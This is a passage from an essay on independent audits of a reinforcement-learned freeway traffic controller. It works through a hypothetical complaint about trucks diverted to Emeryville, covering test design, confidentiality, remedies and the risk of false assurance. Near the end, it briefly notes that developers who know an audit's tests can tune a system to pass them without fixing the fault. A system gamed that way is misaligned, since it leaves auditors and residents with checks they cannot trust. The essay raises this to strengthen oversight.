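White-box access lets the auditor find the worst cases faster by calculating which small change in the input would alter the output most. It can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. If nothing in the network's internal activity distinguishes a slow truck from a car, the policy is unlikely to be treating them differently. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee a fault's absence without further assumptions, but they acknowledge that methods for examining a network's internal activity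 are also imperfect.

Casper and colleagues base their case for white-box access mostly on language and image models, which are far larger than the freeway policy. That policy is a network with three hidden layers of 32 units. If it handled ten cars at once, it would contain about 4,400 adjustable numbers, and an auditor could run millions of queries on an ordinary computer. For a controller of this size, the simulator and training data are probably more useful to an auditor than the network's internal values. Larger controllers, such as those that drive cars, are closer to the language and image models.

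### The diesel complaint as an audit plan

Suppose Emeryville's residents had made a valid demand in June 2021. The auditor's plan might look like this:

| Question | Test | Result that supports the residents | Result that counts against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did truck traffic rise on the streets they named? | Compare counts before and after January 1 with counts on similar streets near another exit | A much larger rise in Emeryville | A similar rise in both places |
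| Does the policy react differently to trucks? | Replace cars with truck-like vehicles in recorded observations | Different recommendations that would slow the truck | The same recommendations |
| Did the connected cars follow the recommendations? | Compare the controller's logs with the cars' own records | They did | They slowed down for other reasons |
| Did the training leave trucks out? | Add heavy vehicles to the simulator, then retrain the policy and compare | The delay shrinks after retraining | Trucks were not delayed in the first place |
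| Do the trucks return to the exit when the controller is off? | Switch it on and off for several weeks at a time | Truck counts in Emeryville fall when it is off | No change |

The replacement test takes little work and could be finished within days, so it should come early. The auditor would describe a truck the way the policy encounters one, as a slow neighbouring vehicle with a large gap in front. A negative result would not clear the controller by itself. Even if the policy treats each truck like a car, trucks might be avoiding the exit because of how all the traffic now moves there. The auditor should also count vehicles by length or weight instead of fuel, because the "diesel" category is faulty.

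The comparison of streets needs a correction for whatever else changed. In Minnesota, the metered freeways had 261 peak-period crashes in the weeks with the meters on and 476 in the same number of weeks with them off, a rise of 82%. But the meters-off weeks came later in the autumn, when days are shorter and the weather is worse. The consultants used data from earlier years to estimate that those weeks would have had 377 crashes even with the meters on. Turning the meters off therefore added 99 crashes, an increase of 26%.

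The same method works for trucks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Emeryville streets went from 80 trucks a day to 140, while the comparison streets went from 90 to 105, a rise of one sixth. Without the controller, Emeryville would then have had about 93 trucks a day, 47 fewer than it did. But nobody may have counted trucks there in 2020, so the auditor might have to rely on old camera footage or delivery companies' location records.

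Caltrans may reply that a navigation app sent the trucks. Only the switch-off test addresses this directly, because an app would keep sending them whether the controller was on or off. In Minnesota, the consultants ignored the first week after the shutdown to let drivers adjust, and truck drivers may need longer to settle on a route. Two four-week periods with the controller on and two with it off would take 16 weeks, during which Caltrans would have to skip at least two rounds of retraining to keep the policy the same.

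Switching a controller off can be dangerous, as the Minnesota crashes show. The risk is probably smaller at the freeway exit, where people drove without the controller until 2021, but someone should watch the crash reports and have the authority to stop the test. The auditor may not need this test if the earlier ones have explained what is happening with the trucks.

### Confidentiality

Operators have three legitimate reasons to withhold material. The company that built the controller may have trade secrets. An attacker could misuse a list of the inputs that make the controller fail. Records from connected cars could reveal when particular people leave home.

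None of these justifies refusing an audit. All 13 systems in Raji and colleagues' survey give auditors some access to confidential information. Casper and colleagues describe ways to limit leaks. An auditor can run tests remotely while the policy stays on the operator's servers, or write the tests on a mock version and have the operator run them on the real one. If that is too restrictive, the auditor can work in a secure room at the operator's premises. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely work on site. Contracts and legal penalties can deter leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

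Remote testing protects a small policy less than a large one, because an auditor with enough queries might be able to build a close copy of a network that has a few thousand parameters. But a road agency has little reason to fear a copy, and in the freeway case Caltrans already shares the terms of the reward function with both cities.

The residents need only an answer to each of their questions, the truck counts behind each answer, and a statement of which policies the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's leaders and, in some cases, to regulators. Someone independent should check the redactions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done this for a company's safety document by reading the unredacted text and commenting publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

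Combining the data can also protect drivers' privacy. But if the published table merges buses and motorcycles with cars because there are too few to report separately, it will hide the groups most likely to have been overlooked. Adding up several weeks of data for each group would usually be better.

### What must follow the findings

The operator should have to publish the report and reply to each finding by a fixed date. Sixty days would be enough for Caltrans to accept a finding and propose a correction, or to reject it and give reasons. An operator can easily misuse a report that only it sees. HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read its audit.

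The US body that oversees audit firms keeps certain defects confidential if the firm fixes them within 12 months, which gives the firm a reason to act. For a traffic controller, this compromise on publication would suit a security weakness that an attacker could exploit, but not a finding about trucks, because residents already live with the effect and Caltrans would replace the policy eight or nine times in a year.

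The right remedy depends on what the auditor finds:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The controller did not cause the effect | Publish the evidence and close the demand |
| It caused a moderate harm | Correct the simulator, reward function or safeguards, or publish reasons for not doing so |
| A recent version caused a serious harm and an earlier one did not | Return to the earlier version while engineers correct the fault |
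| Every version causes a serious harm | Suspend the controller, if traffic is safer without it |
| The operator destroyed or withheld the records | Presume that the controller caused the effect until the operator proves otherwise |

The quickest remedy is a rollback to an earlier version, which Gilbert and colleagues include among the options for Caltrans. It would not have helped Emeryville, because every version had the diesel fault. Caltrans would have had to retrain the controller with trucks in the simulation or turn it off.

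An auditor can measure the effects of a remedy but shouldn't decide how to balance them. In Minnesota, the consultants found that the meters' benefits were about five times the cost of the whole congestion-management system. They also found that about 70% of travellers in the test corridors wanted MnDOT to change how the meters worked, while about 10% wanted the old settings back. MnDOT shortened the meters' hours and made the signals turn green sooner.

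A second evaluation in 2001 found that this had drawbacks. Freeway speeds were 5% to 10% lower than in 2000, and safety had not returned to its level before the shutdown, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. But the share of commuters who wanted to abolish the meters had fallen from 21% to about 14%, according to another of the department's summaries. An engineer might think the system had become worse while a driver who used to wait at a ramp thought it had improved, so the choice belongs to officials who answer to both.

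The study ended with that second evaluation. In March 2002 MnDOT began timing 30% of the meters in the study area automatically, based on traffic and ramp queues. The results from 2000 and 2001 therefore provided little information about how those meters behaved after the change.

This would happen much faster with a learned controller. If an audit of the freeway exit took four months, Caltrans would have replaced the audited policy two or three times by the end, unless it had paused retraining. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions their findings depend on, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. To avoid a full audit after every retraining, the auditor could give the operator a set of automated tests to run on each new policy, such as the one that replaces cars with trucks. The auditor would return if a policy failed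 a test or the operator changed the reward function.

Some of those tests should stay secret. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a system's outputs to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Measurements on the road are harder to manipulate, so the truck counts in Emeryville should continue for at least a year after the fix.

### Which audits lead to change

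Even a good audit may change nothing. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic studies, along with work by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants, and found that only some audits led to consequences such as a redesign, a fine or a ban. Of the audits it compared, those by journalists had the most impact. For example, The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, examined an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich patients in cities, and officials abandoned the algorithm.

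That ranking is less informative than it looks. Birhane and colleagues chose two of the most prominent outlets for journalism, while their academic sample included hundreds of ordinary conference papers. A random sample of newspaper investigations might have looked much less impressive. They also acknowledge that academic work often takes years to have an effect.

Birhane and colleagues found that audits had more effect when the auditors named a specific target and said what it should do. Critics said HireVue's audit was too general to support any particular demand, and the company announced changes only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Birhane and colleagues concluded that the timing of an audit and the type of auditor mattered less than its goals, design and scope, and how the auditors communicated the results.

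A report on the freeway exit should therefore name the policy versions that slowed trucks, the office responsible and the correction it recommends. The correction should be specific enough to check, such as "Caltrans should retrain the policy with heavy vehicles in the simulator by October 1, and publish truck counts for these six streets." Caltrans could easily accept a recommendation to "improve its engagement with stakeholders," but no one could check whether it had complied.

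Raji and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion using evidence from many unrelated fields. They argue that an audit may be no different from one the company carries out itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope, controls access and is required to do little afterwards. They also note that these features may depend on each other, so that good access achieves little without independence. They acknowledge that their evidence is selective, but the Gujarat trial supports the same conclusion with a much better method.

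### False assurance

Audit washing works because a favourable result from even a narrow test can persuade people to stop investigating. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method devised by the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this result did not address the legal challenges over how the company had collected images of people's faces.

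How the auditor works affects this risk. Lam and colleagues, most of whom work for an audit firm, distinguish between testing a system directly and checking the evidence from the operator's own tests. Their procedure uses the second approach, partly because auditors may not judge their own tests impartially, but they accept that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Outsiders who demand an audit usually distrust the operator's evidence already, so direct testing is worth the extra cost in these cases, and a second auditor can check the results by rerunning the saved policy.

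Even an honest test can mislead if it is too small. Suppose that truck counts on one Emeryville street vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 20, and that the auditor compares 20 weekdays with the controller on and 20 with it off. If the days are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

20 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 6.3 trucks a day

At the usual 5% significance level, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true difference is at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 18 trucks a day. If the controller added ten trucks a day, the test would miss the increase about two times in three. "No significant effect" would then be an accurate summary, but residents would probably read it as "no effect", so the report should state the smallest effect the test could reliably have detected.

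Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far the auditor relied on the company's word. Only the highest level would let an auditor rule out serious deception, and they don't think that level is feasible yet for leading AI companies. Serious deception may be easier to rule out for a traffic controller, because residents can count trucks without the operator's help.

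Because a favourable report can give false assurance, it shouldn't protect the operator from a new demand about a street, group or policy version that the auditor didn't test. Otherwise, Caltrans could commission a quick audit of car traffic at the exit and use it to reject the next complaint about trucks.
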